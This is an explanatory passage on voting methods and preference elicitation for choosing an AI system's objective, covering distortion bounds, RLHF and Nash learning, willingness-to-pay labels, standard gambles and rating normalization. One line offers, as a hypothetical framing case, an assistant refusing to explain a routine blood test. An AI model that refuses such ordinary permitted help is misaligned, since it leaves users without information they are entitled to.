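Selective questioning saves nothing on a short list. With base-2 logarithms and no constant in front, log² m is about 11 questions for ten candidates, so you might as well ask people to rate all ten. For a hundred candidates, it is about 44 questions instead of a hundred ratings. In the health assistant's case, one question is enough to learn every rating, because A and B are already at the ends of the scale and only C's rating is missing.

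### Bounds that treat preferences as distances

The distortion results that look best for rankings come from a model in which stakeholders and candidates are points in a space, and stakeholders prefer candidates closer to them. In this model, rankings alone can guarantee a winner whose total distance to stakeholders is at most 3 times the smallest possible, however many candidates there are. In 2020, Gkatzelis and colleagues found a rule that achieves this ratio, and no rule can guarantee a lower one without using randomness. Even picking a random stakeholder's favourite gives a ratio slightly below 3 on average.

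The guarantee of 3 for any list depends on a distance model that rules out the kind of compromise the health assistant offers. Say that a stakeholder's distance from an objective is 1 minus their rating. A supporter of A is then at distance 1 from B. Going from that person to B by way of C and then a supporter of B cannot be shorter than going directly. If the supporter of A rates C at a and the supporter of B rates it at b, this detour has length (1 − a) + (1 − b), so a + b can be at most 1. Under this restriction, the two camps cannot both rate C at 0.8, and C's total can never be higher than A's. Relying on the bound of 3 here therefore means assuming in advance that C is not the best choice. Gonczarowski and colleagues also call the distance assumption hard to justify in most areas of interest.

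In *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026) used the distance model to study what happens if voters can mark some steps in their ranking as strong. In their example, Alice and Bob both rank pizza above steak and steak above a burger. Alice likes pizza slightly better, while Bob is a vegetarian and can't eat the other two. A mark between pizza and steak on Bob's ballot would show this difference.

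If the marks are voluntary, the guarantee stays at 3, because everyone might leave them out. If everyone must mark every strong step, a missing mark is informative too, and the guarantee can fall below 3 by an amount that depends on the length of the list and where the marks appear. If a step counts as strong when the preferred candidate is at most half as far away as the next, no rule can guarantee less than 2 for three candidates or less than 2.88 for ten. With ten candidates, then, the marks may add very little in the worst case. They help most when people have a strong preference near the top of their ranking, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues think is common in real elections. Organisers can ask for the marks, but they can't check that a missing one means a weak preference.

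### Typical results instead of worst cases

A worst case, such as all 100 stakeholders liking C exactly as much as their favourite, may be very unlikely. Gonczarowski and colleagues therefore ask which rule does best on average over the possible ratings, given the rankings. They assume that every rating is drawn independently from one distribution, which the organisers need not know.

With two candidates, the answer is majority rule, whatever the distribution of ratings. With more, the proposed rule is binomial voting, which gives a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. For three candidates, the points are 7, 4 and 1. These are equally spaced, so the rule is the Borda rule on another scale, and it picks A for the health assistant. Its guarantee is modest. If ratings lie between 0 and 1 and their median is 0.5, the expected total rating is at least a quarter of the highest that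 any rule could reach.

If ratings for the health assistant are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, a person's first, second and third choices average 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A's expected total is then 52.5, C's is 50 and B's is 47.5. So the rankings lead to the right choice on average, and C is so close behind A that choosing wrongly between them would make little difference.

This is reassuring only if ratings are independent. With 100 independent second choices, C's total would fall between about 46 and 54 in 95% of cases, and a total of 80 would practically never happen. But organisers who follow the earlier advice on drawing up the list will have included C because they hope both camps will like it. People's ratings of C will then be high together if the organisers succeed, and may be low together if they don't. The average-case results therefore suit a list of unrelated options better than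 one built around a compromise.

### What comparisons of AI answers can recover

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses even less information than a ranking, often a single comparison per person. The usual method assumes that everyone shares one set of hidden scores for the answers, and that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. Training finds the scores that best fit the observed choices.

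Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the match with the Borda rule described earlier. An answer's Borda score is the probability that it beats a randomly drawn rival. When the model fits as well as possible, its predicted probability that an answer beats a random rival must equal the observed probability, for every answer. That predicted probability rises with the answer's fitted score, so fitted scores and Borda scores rank the answers in the same order.

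Real reward models have to generalise from some answers to others, so they cannot score each answer independently, and they can violate even basic properties of the Borda rule. For example, Ge and colleagues constructed cases in which every rater prefers one answer to another, but the trained model scores the second answer higher.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much value such training can lose when people's ratings differ and their choices are noisy. In their model, a person picks X over Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the person's rating of X minus their rating of Y, and β measures how consistently people choose. At β = 5, someone who rates X at 1 and Y at 0 picks X 99% of the time, but someone who rates X only 0.2 higher than Y picks it 73% of the time.

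This kind of noise helps because it makes the results depend on how strongly people feel. Suppose A, B and C were answers and the health assistant's stakeholders compared them at β = 5. C would win 59% of its comparisons with A if everyone rated C at 0.8, but only 38% if everyone rated it at 0.3, so the comparisons would favor the better answer in both cases. If β were above about 11.5, however, people would choose so consistently that A would win most of its comparisons with C even if everyone rated C at 0.8.

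Even noisy comparisons can't always show which option has the higher average rating. At β = 5, X and Y would each win half the time if all raters were indifferent between them. The same would happen if 32% preferred X by the whole scale and 68% preferred Y by a fifth of it, but X's average rating would then be 0.18 higher than Y's. Gölz and colleagues prove that, because of cases like this, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 1.08 at β = 1 or 2.53 at β = 5 if each person makes one comparison. For large β, this limit is close to β/2.

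An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average, rather than relying on one set of scores. The Borda rule does worse, with a distortion of at least about β for large β, which is twice the optimum. Gölz and colleagues could show only that its distortion grows no faster than β².

The gap between Nash learning and standard reward learning widens when developers keep the tuned model close to the original, as they usually do. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, measured against the best model within the same distance of the original. The distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. These are again worst-case results, so they don't show that chatbots trained in the standard way have distortion this high.

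In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) simulated one comparison per person from real ratings of four coffees, then measured the results on held-out ratings. For the group that did worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28. Their own method, which can give different groups different coffees, reduced this to 1.08. Stakeholders who must share one objective can't use that method, but the 1.28 result suggests that single comparisons can do tolerably well when there are few options and people's tastes are not too far apart.

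### The case for the simpler ballot

The usual argument for rankings is that they take less effort. Anshelevich and colleagues point out that people find it much easier to compare options than to put numbers on them, and may not know what their own numbers are. A careless rating could mislead the organisers more than no rating. This argument is strongest when the list is long and stakeholders are busy, and weaker when there are three objectives and one of them needs a number.

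Simpler ballots also remove the need to compare one person's 0.8 with another's. *Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to propose plans, has simulated stakeholders rank them, and develops the highest-scoring ones further. It uses the Borda rule to avoid both numerical ratings and comparisons between people. But its version of Borda still compares people because, like the equal-loss rule, it treats a step in one person's ranking as equal to a step in another's, apart from an influence weight for each stakeholder.

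When Tanugula and colleagues replaced the Borda rule with simple averaging, the quality of the plans fell by 2.4 points out of 50. This is weak evidence for using rankings in a real vote, because the 30 scenarios were synthetic, the stakeholders were simulated, and language models scored the plans on qualities such as feasibility and clarity. Nobody measured whether real stakeholders liked the results.

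In his 2018 chapter *Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem*, Mahendra Prasad recommends approval voting for the highest-level decisions in AI design, according to *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023). His aim is to maximise consent instead of total benefit. He also expects approval ballots to be harder to manipulate than rankings.

Consent is a natural standard for a decision that sets the terms for everything the system does later, and a plain "no" is easier to understand than a rating of 0.2. If the organisers care more about how many people can accept an objective than about how much they like it, distortion is the wrong measure of an approval vote, because it measures how much people like the winner in total, which the vote isn't meant to maximise. People could still disagree about how acceptable an objective must be to get a yes, and in the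 health assistant's case that threshold decides whether A or C wins. Whichever standard they use, the organisers need to say on the ballot what a yes commits people to.

Organisers who care about the total can often still use a fairly simple ballot. If they expect 90% of stakeholders to share a favourite, rankings are enough, since the risk is at most 1.11 when everyone uses the whole scale. If they expect a split closer to 55–45, with a possible compromise on the list, they can ask for a ranking and add one question about how highly each person rates the middle objective.

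## Asking people how strongly they prefer each objective

That question can take several forms. The table shows each form as worded for a supporter of A, with the expected answer if that person values C at 0.8 on a scale where B is 0 and A is 1.

| Method | Question | Answer if C is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | If A is 100 and B is 0, where would you put C? | 80 |
| Verbal grade | Is C excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible? | Probably "good" |
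| Dividing points | How would you divide 100 points among the three, in proportion to their value to you? | A 56, C 44, B 0 |
| Standard gamble | What chance of getting A, and otherwise B, would be as good as C for certain? | 80% |
| Willingness to pay | What is the most you would pay to have A instead of B? And C instead of B? | Amounts in the ratio 5 to 4, such as $100 and $80 |
| Range | What are the lowest and highest numbers you could defend for C? | Perhaps 70 and 90 |

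Real answers are rarely this consistent. The same person may rate C at 60, demand an 80% chance in the gamble and refuse to name a sum of money.

### Rating scales and verbal grades

Rating scales are the easiest method for respondents, who know them from customer surveys and need only a few seconds per objective. For the total-rating rule, equal distances on the scale should represent equal differences in value, so that moving from 0 to 20 is as big an improvement as moving from 60 to 80, but the format doesn't ensure that people answer this way. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes a similar objection to scales with a few fixed steps, because a score of 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as 1 out of 5.

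A rating scale with too few steps can change which objective wins. Suppose all 100 of the health assistant's stakeholders value C at 0.6, so C beats A by 60 to 55. On a five-step scale (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1), the nearest step is 0.5, so C gets 50 and A wins. On a seven-step scale, the nearest step is 0.67, so C wins. Rounding errors tend to cancel out when people's values differ, but here everyone rounds the same way. A scale from 0 to 100 reduces the problem, although many people will still round to the nearest ten.

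With verbal grades, someone has to convert the words into numbers. If everyone calls C "good", C wins when "good" counts as 0.75, but A wins when it counts as 0.5. The organisers should therefore publish the conversion before anyone votes.

The wording of the question matters too. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, collected 228 proposals for reducing the harm that generative AI could do to the news. They asked members of the public how far they agreed with proposals, from 1 to 7, and separately how much priority each should have, since a person can agree completely with a proposal and still think it matters little. Similarly, someone asked whether they agree with candidate objective C might answer 7, but also give A a 7 and B a 6. Asking where C lies between their favourite and their last choice gives an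 answer closer to what the total-rating rule requires.

The people who suggested the proposals first read short stories about the harms. Barnett and colleagues used stories written by a language model because human authors tended to mix several harms into one story. The health assistant's organisers could use the fasting plan in the same way, but they would need other cases too. A ballot that opened with a user starving would probably raise B's ratings, and one that opened with an assistant refusing to explain a routine blood test would probably raise A's.

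### Dividing points

Some surveys give each person 100 points to divide among the options. An option's points represent its share of the total value the person sees in the list. Dividing a fixed total forces people to think about trade-offs, since giving one option more points leaves fewer for the others.

Dividing a fixed number of points also penalises people who like several options. Suppose B's 45 supporters also see some merit in A and rate it at 0.5 instead of 0. On a rating scale, C beats A by 80 to 77.5. If everyone divides their points in proportion to these ratings, each supporter of A still gives about 56 points to A and 44 to C, while each supporter of B now gives about 43 to B, 35 to C and 22 to A. A then wins with about 4,034 points to C's 4,010. B's supporters rate C as highly as before, but their support for C counts for less because they also like A somewhat.

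People asked to divide a budget of points among objectives are likely to treat the task as a vote and give everything to their favourite, or to give up on the arithmetic and split the points evenly. Both are more tempting when the list is long. Quadratic voting, a remedy for exaggeration, also gives people a budget, but each extra vote for the same option uses more of it than the last.

### The standard gamble

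Health researchers use the standard gamble to value states of illness, and its theory goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. A supporter of A chooses between getting C for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability q and B otherwise. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the lottery is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. When the person has no preference between the two options, q equals their value for C.

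Most people can't name that probability straight away, so the interviewer narrows it down. A supporter of A who values C at 0.8 chooses C when the lottery offers A at 50%, and again at 75%. They choose the lottery at 87.5%, and again at 81.25%. These four answers show that they value C between 0.75 and 0.8125. Supporters of B answer the same questions with A and B swapped. With ten objectives, each person has eight between their favourite and last choice, so the same precision would take about 32 choices per person.

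A single gamble can be useful even without this search. The organisers can ask everyone to choose between C and a lottery that gives A with 55% probability and B with 45%. Anyone who chooses C passes the test that Heitzig and Simmons use for a potential consensus, and nobody has to give their preferences a number. The organisers do need to know the size of each camp first.

People's answers usually rate C too high. People who dislike risk demand a better lottery before they give up a certain outcome, and many people place extra value on certainty itself. Suppose each person's answer is the square root of their actual strength of preference for C. If that strength is 0.4 for everyone, they all answer 0.63, and C beats A in the 55–45 case, whereas it would have lost at 0.4. A stakeholder who will not accept any risk of B would put C at 1.

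Economists disagree about whether values inferred from people's choices between gambles should be added up across people. John Harsanyi thought they should. Critics, including Amartya Sen, replied that these values mix how much a person wants something with how that person feels about risk. The organisers do not need to settle this disagreement if ratings and gambles select the same objective.

### Willingness to pay

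Another approach is to ask how much of something else a person would give up to get what they prefer. Whitfill and Slocum showed people two chatbot answers to the same prompt, asked which was better, and then asked the most they would pay to get that answer instead of the worse one.

People need to be asked how strongly they prefer each objective because comparisons between answers don't always determine which system they want. Suppose two versions of a chatbot differ on only two prompts. Version 1 gives the better answer about a drug dose, and version 2 gives the better answer about a recipe. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the dose and the other about the recipe, so they want different versions. Because their comparisons are identical, a training method that uses only comparisons must choose the same version for both developers, and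 it will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

The proof assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. Inconsistent choices can reveal how strong preferences are, as the previous section explained, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that this doesn't work when nearly everyone agrees. Almost everyone will choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the two improvements look equally important in the data. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so developers can't measure how consistently people choose between those two answers.

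Whitfill and Slocum prove that training can always find the best available model if people state what each improvement is worth to them and there are enough answers to cover all prompts and responses. The proof assumes that the stated amounts are accurate and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person.

They hired five people, some undergraduates and some freelancers, and collected over 25,000 judgments. The labellers said that naming an amount took about 6–10% longer than just choosing, but nobody timed this formally. In one example, the better answer listed some common data structures and the worse one was only a spreadsheet error message, and the difference was worth 6.34. In another, both answers explained what a nuclear family is, and the difference was worth 0.13.

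The labellers stated hypothetical amounts of money. Whitfill and Slocum cite experiments in which hypothetical and real amounts were not very different, although the 2005 meta-analysis they rely on found that the hypothetical amount was typically about 1.35 times the real one. If everyone overstates by the same proportion, the relative values stay the same. For some judgments, the labellers gave each improvement a value relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of an amount of money.

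#### Did the amounts improve training?

Whitfill and Slocum compared two ways of training a model directly on people's judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only which answer people preferred, while their variant also tries to match how much better people judged it to be. On judgments held back from training, the variant's squared error in predicting these stated amounts was 55.92% lower than DPO's. This shows that the amounts contain a pattern that a model can learn and that isn't available from comparisons alone. The test doesn't establish whether the amounts measure what people really value, because it checked predictions only against other stated amounts.

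A small experiment tested that more directly. Labellers judged answers to three prompts, and each method used those judgments to choose between two models that differed only on those prompts. The labellers then said which model they preferred overall. The variant chose correctly in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the variant was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. Either choice counted as correct when the labeller liked both models equally, so these two figures add up to more than 100%. This is the best evidence in the paper that asking for amounts helps, because the methods' choices were checked against a separate judgment about the whole model.

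In a larger simulation, a reward model both supplied the preferences and scored the results. The variant's average score was 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. But the simulated amounts had no errors, unlike the amounts people give.

The results with the real judgments were weaker:

| Measure | DPO | Variant using amounts |
|---|---|---|
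| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by a language model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Neither method did much better than chance on the first measure. The variant did better on the comparisons that mattered more and worse on style, as expected if it uses the amounts to set priorities. The size of its advantage depended heavily on how closely the trained model had to stay to the original. At one setting, it led by 65% to 50% on the first measure, and at another both methods scored 34%. The two methods performed about equally on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

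#### One developer or many stakeholders

Whitfill and Slocum model the preferences of a single developer, and they say that they don't address how to combine the preferences of different people. A single developer can compare a dollar spent on a better dose with a dollar spent on a better recipe because both come from the same budget, but this reasoning doesn't extend to stakeholders with separate budgets.

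Suppose the health assistant's stakeholders have to choose between A and B. A's 55 supporters would each pay $20 to get their way, and B's 45 supporters would each pay $100. The totals are $1,100 for A and $4,500 for B. B's supporters may care more, or they may just be richer. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the spread of those amounts, which removes general differences in wealth but also any real difference in how much people care.

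Organisers can still use money to place C on one person's scale. Someone who would pay $100 for A instead of B and $80 for C instead of B puts C at 0.8. Someone who would pay $10 and $8 also puts C at 0.8. This works as long as the sums are small enough that losing the last dollar matters to each person about as much as losing the first.

### Grades given as ranges

People can show that they are unsure by giving a range instead of a single number. If every stakeholder puts C between 0.7 and 0.9, C beats A whether the organisers count the lower or the upper ends of the ranges. If everyone answers 0.5 to 0.8, C loses at the lower end and wins at the upper end, so the vote is inconclusive. Ranges require one more number per objective. A range may mean that someone is unsure what the assistant would do under C, or that they know what it would do but are unsure how much they like it. The organisers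 can ask a follow-up question to find out which.

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses fuzzy numbers, each a range with a low, middle and high value. It derives these ranges from people's ordinary ratings of two answers, rather than asking people to state them, and uses a fixed table to convert the gap between the ratings. Equal ratings become 0.4–0.6, a one-point gap in favour of the first answer becomes 0.6–0.8, and a bigger gap becomes 0.8–1. The method then combines the ranges into one number that sets how strongly training favours an answer.

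On 200 test cases where annotators had agreed, a model trained this way chose the preferred answer 90% of the time, compared with 79.5% for standard DPO. A model trained with single numbers instead of ranges scored 85.5%. The ranges seem unlikely to explain this nine-case difference, because every range in the table is its middle value plus or minus 0.1. Averaging such ranges gives another range of the same width, and the method then takes its centre, which is the same number the middle values alone would give. Ranges that people state themselves, with different widths, could add information.

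Pan and colleagues also give more weight to criteria on which annotators agree, because they treat agreement as a sign of reliability. That may work for rating chatbot answers, but it would be a mistake when stakeholders are in opposed camps, because their disagreement is the reason for holding a vote.

### Learning strength from choices

Another method is to infer strength of preference from people's choices, without asking for numbers. One choice per person is not enough. Suppose 100 people each compare X with Y once, and 50 choose X and 50 choose Y. This could happen if everyone were indifferent and chose at random, or if half strongly preferred X and the other half strongly preferred Y.

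The difference matters to anyone who wants to avoid answers that divide people. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but multiplying people's values instead of adding them ranks the first answer higher. Any rule that separates the two answers in this way needs data that show how the values vary from person to person.

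Asking each person to choose twice helps distinguish an indifferent population from a sharply split one. Let q be the probability that a given person chooses X. One choice per person reveals only the average of q, which is 0.5 in both cases. If everyone chooses twice, the share who choose X both times is the average of q², which is 25% when everyone is indifferent and 50% when the population is sharply split. Subtracting the square of the average q gives the variance of q across people, which is 0 for the indifferent population and 0.25 for the split one.

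Halpern and colleagues report a more general result for models in which a person's preferences depend in a simple way on known features of the answers. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences in the population, as long as the organisers can tell which comparisons came from the same person. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that even the average value people place on an answer can't be worked out from anonymous comparisons.

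Repeating a question also works only if the second answer is independent of the first. People who remember what they chose may choose it again, which makes an indifferent population look split. And if people are perfectly consistent, asking again gives no information about how strong their preferences are.

#### Choosing the best of three

Questions with three options can reveal patterns that pairwise questions miss. Suppose all six possible rankings of A, B and C are equally common in one population, while in another, half the people rank them ACB and half BCA. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. But when people choose the best of all three, each option gets a third of the choices in the first population, while in the second A and B get half each and C gets none. The organisers would learn that the second population has two opposed camps that both rank C second, but not how much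 either camp likes C.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025). Pairwise choices can't show whether people who like one option also tend to like another, but best-of-three choices can, given some assumptions about how people choose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that when groups have systematically different preferences, pairwise choices can mix those preferences so that no later analysis can separate them without extra assumptions.

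In a forced choice, someone who thinks that X and Y are equally good, or that both are terrible, still has to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in such data comes from lasting differences between people, from people whose answers didn't fit either option, or from both. A "no preference" button takes almost no effort to add and separates at least some of these people from those who prefer one option.

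#### How long people take

If people vote on a screen, their response times can be recorded with no extra effort from them. People usually choose quickly when they much prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. Someone who takes two seconds to choose A over B but nine seconds to choose A over C probably likes C quite a lot. Halpern and colleagues list response time among the signals that could reveal how strong preferences are.

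Response speed also depends on other things, such as the length of the text, how well the person reads and whether they are interrupted, so it makes sense to compare a person's times only with their own times on similar questions. Some people will also take longer because they care more about a choice as serious as a system's objective. Response times are better for finding answers that need a follow-up question than for estimating C.

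### Whether people give the same answer twice

All these methods assume that people have fairly stable preferences. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10–18% of the time. They did so more often when they found the decision difficult and took longer over it.

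A rate like that could change the result of a close vote. If 15% of each camp named the wrong favourite, the expected split between A and B would shrink from 55–45 to 53.5–46.5, and B would win about one time in eight. Kidney allocation may be a poor guide to votes on AI objectives, because some stakeholders will have held firm views for years and others will never have thought about the question.

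Keswani and colleagues (2025) later interviewed 20 people about the same kind of decision. Participants sometimes changed their minds while explaining their reasons and sometimes lacked confidence in their answers. Some of the instability may therefore come from people working out what they think, in which case a second round of questions would give a better answer than the first.

Agreement between people is easier to measure than the consistency of one person's answers over time, and researchers report it more often. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a small test set. In one of the datasets that Pan and colleagues used, annotators disagreed on 39% of the examples. These figures don't measure how consistent each person is, because people who disagree with each other might still each give the same answer a week later.

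Ratings are less sensitive to random changes than votes for a favourite, because small errors cancel out in the total. Suppose each person's rating of C varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard deviation of the average over 100 people would be only 0.02. In the health assistant's case, C leads A by 0.25 per person, so random error is very unlikely to change the winner. If everyone valued C at 0.57, its lead would be 0.02, and A would win about one time in six.

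#### Habits in using the scale

Habits don't cancel out in this way. Some people rarely go above 80 or below 20, while others use almost only the two ends. These habits vary between countries. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) compared how secondary school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States used rating scales. Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than North American students, and American students chose the ends more often than any other group. The differences were too small to change the comparisons of average answers between countries.

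People's habits in using a rating scale could still matter in a vote about a compromise. Fixing the favourite at 100 and the last choice at 0 removes the effect of these habits at the ends of the scale, but people who are drawn to the midpoint will now put C near 50. If everyone who valued C at 0.8 did this, its total would fall from 80 to 50 and A would win. If only B's supporters did it, C would still win with 66.5. Rescaling each ballot using only its two ends can't correct this.

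### Whom to question when the budget is short

Interviewing every stakeholder with a standard gamble may cost too much. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a similar problem in AI training. A language model guesses which of two answers each person would prefer, based on a profile of that person. The developers can afford to replace only some of these guesses with the person's real choice. The method picks the choices to buy one at a time, each time taking the one with the largest estimated benefit:

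benefit ≈ (s / M) × w × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

Here s is the expected error in the guess, M is the number of questions per person, and w is the weight the developers give that person. U measures how accurately the data represent the person so far, and ε is a small constant. The parameter ρ is at most 1, and lower values direct more questions to people the data represent badly. The main experiments set ε to 0.5 and ρ to −5, so a person with U at 0.7 gets about 2.5 times the priority of someone with U at 0.9 if the other terms are equal.

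Ding and colleagues tested this on existing datasets with synthetic preferences, revealing the recorded choices for 20% of the comparisons. In the African collection, the data's average accuracy score rose from 81.9% to 90.4%, while picking comparisons at random raised it to 85.5%. Models trained on these data achieved 75–86% of the improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought.

Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people and lowering ρ to −5 raised the accuracy of that group's data by about 4 points and reduced the overall average by at most 0.2. But in the two collections where Ding and colleagues checked, changing these priorities had almost no effect on the trained model, with each measure shifting by at most 0.13 points.

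In a vote on objectives, their method is more useful for choosing whom to interview than for deciding how to handle everyone else. Suppose the health assistant's organisers question 20 of the 100 stakeholders and have a language model guess how the other 80 would rate C. If the model guesses 0.45 for people who would have answered 0.8, C's total falls to 52 and A wins because of the model's error.

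It is safer to use the 20 interviews to estimate each camp's average rating and then weight the averages by camp size. In sampling theory, the recommended split of interviews is proportional to each camp's size times the standard deviation of its ratings. If ratings of C have a standard deviation of 0.1 among A's 55 supporters and 0.3 among B's 45, about 6 interviews should go to A's supporters and 14 to B's. A small pilot can provide estimates of the two standard deviations.

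### Checks before using the data

The organisers should decide on these checks, and on what to do with ballots that fail them, before they know which objective is winning. Otherwise they could throw out the ballots they dislike.

- **Understanding.** Describe a new case, such as a user asking for the maximum dose of a painkiller, and ask what the assistant would do under each objective. People who get this wrong need a better explanation before they rate anything.
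- **Order.** Ask for a ranking separately and compare it with the ratings. Someone who ranks C above B but rates it lower has probably read the scale upside down.
- **Unused scales.** Look for ballots that give every objective the same number. The person may really be indifferent, or may have clicked through without reading, and a short follow-up question can usually tell which.
- **Repetition.** Ask a random sample again after a week or two, with the objectives in a different order. Compare the average change in each camp with the winner's lead, since a shift in one direction matters more than random variation.
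- **A second method.** Put the standard gamble to some of the people who have already rated C. If their ratings average 0.5 and their gambles average 0.7, the method decides the winner in a 55–45 split, and the organisers have to defend the one they use.
- **Missing people.** Compare the response rates of the camps. If 50 of A's 55 supporters reply but only 20 of B's 45, A's share of the ballots rises from 55% to 71%, and C needs an average rating above 0.71 to win.

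## Putting different people's ratings on a common scale

The checks above can detect a careless ballot, but they can't show whether one stakeholder's 0.8 means as much as another's. The total-rating rule adds the two together, so the organisers need a reason for treating them as equal.

Written definitions of each score help less than you might expect. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno (2021) studied a competition in which 63 judges scored student papers, each reading between three and five. The judges had a key in which 7 meant the minimum standard for publication in certain journals and 3 or 4 meant that the paper needed a major revision. One judge gave a paper's modelling a 4 but ranked the paper first among those they had read, while another gave the same modelling a 7 and ranked the paper third. The first judge was probably stricter, although the two had read different papers. In another case,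 one judge gave a paper 2 for its contribution to the field and four others gave it 7 or 8. The score alone can't show whether that judge was using the scale strictly or had a low opinion of the paper, but the judge also ranked it fifth, so the 2 may reflect a low opinion.

### Rescaling one person's ratings

A stakeholder's preferences stay the same if you multiply all their ratings by one positive number and then add or subtract a constant. Wolfert (2026) explains in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* that these changes preserve the ratios between differences in ratings, and that the ratings' meaning lies in those ratios. For example, a supporter of A who rates A, C and B at 1, 0.8 and 0 gives up a fifth of the gap between A and B by accepting C, and so does one who rates them at 70, 66 and 50. Squaring the ratings does change the preferences they express, because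 the first set becomes 1, 0.64 and 0, and accepting C then gives up more than a third of the gap.

Adding a constant to one person's ratings raises every candidate's total equally, so it can't change the winner, but multiplying those ratings by a constant can. If one supporter of A rated the candidates 100, 80 and 0 while everyone else used ratings between 0 and 1, that ballot would count as much as a hundred others. Choosing a common scale therefore means choosing a multiplier for each stakeholder. If the organisers refuse to choose, Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem applies.

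### Range, unit-sum and variance scaling

Three methods work out the multiplier from the ratings themselves. Each replaces a stakeholder's rating u(x) of candidate x with a new number:

- **Range:** (u(x) − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)
- **Unit-sum:** (u(x) − lowest rating) / (sum of all the stakeholder's ratings, after subtracting the lowest from each)
- **Variance:** (u(x) − average rating) / standard deviation of the ratings

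A stakeholder who rates everything the same gets 0 throughout and has no effect on the result.

Range scaling gives each person's favourite option a 1 and their last choice a 0. The health assistant's ballot already does this, because it asks people to place C between those two ends. Economists call the sum of range-scaled ratings relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that it is the only rule meeting a weakened version of Arrow's conditions when people have preferences over lotteries. The main change is to the independence condition, which no longer requires the collective order to ignore how strongly people feel. Dhillon and Mertens argue that any rule comparing strength of preference across people has to drop this requirement, because a person's preferences show how much they prefer X to Y only through comparisons with other options. Karni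 and Weymark reach the same rule by adding to John Harsanyi's axioms an impartiality condition for cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

Range scaling can be defended as fair because nobody gains influence by having more extreme feelings. But it also means that someone who barely cares which objective wins counts as much as someone who cares a great deal. The organisers can't correct this without an outside measure of how much each person has at stake, so they should present equal ranges as a decision about fairness, not as a finding about how strongly people feel.

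*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) gives an argument from voting for unit-sum scaling. If each person has a total of 1 to spread over the candidates, each has something like one vote and an equal say. This sounds as fair as giving everyone's ratings the same range, but the two methods can lead to different objectives.

Suppose A's 55 supporters still rate A at 1, C at 0.8 and B at 0, but B's 45 supporters now rate B at 1, C at 0.2 and A at 0.

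| Scale | A | C | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 55 | 53 | 45 | A |
| Unit-sum | 30.6 | 31.9 | 37.5 | B |
| Variance | 9.3 | 4.6 | −13.9 | A |

Unit-sum scaling divides the ratings of A's supporters by 1.8 and those of B's supporters by 1.2, so each supporter of B counts as much as 1.5 supporters of A. That is enough for B to win despite the 55–45 split in A's favor. B wins whenever this relative weight is above 55/45, or about 1.22, and A wins whenever it is below. C can't win outright at any weight.

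As when people divide a fixed number of points, B's supporters gain weight because they think little of C.

#### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give a more general objection to unit-sum scaling. They mainly discuss how to decide when you are unsure which moral theory is right, but they expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people too. If one camp rates three options 1, 0.8 and 0, and another rates them 0, 0.2 and 1, the ratings are mirror images, and it is hard to see why either camp should have more say. Unit-sum scaling favours people who dislike most of the options, which here means the second camp. Fixing the gap between each person's favourite and their average rating has the opposite bias, and would make each member of the first camp count for 1.5 members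 of the second. Range and variance scaling treat the two camps equally.

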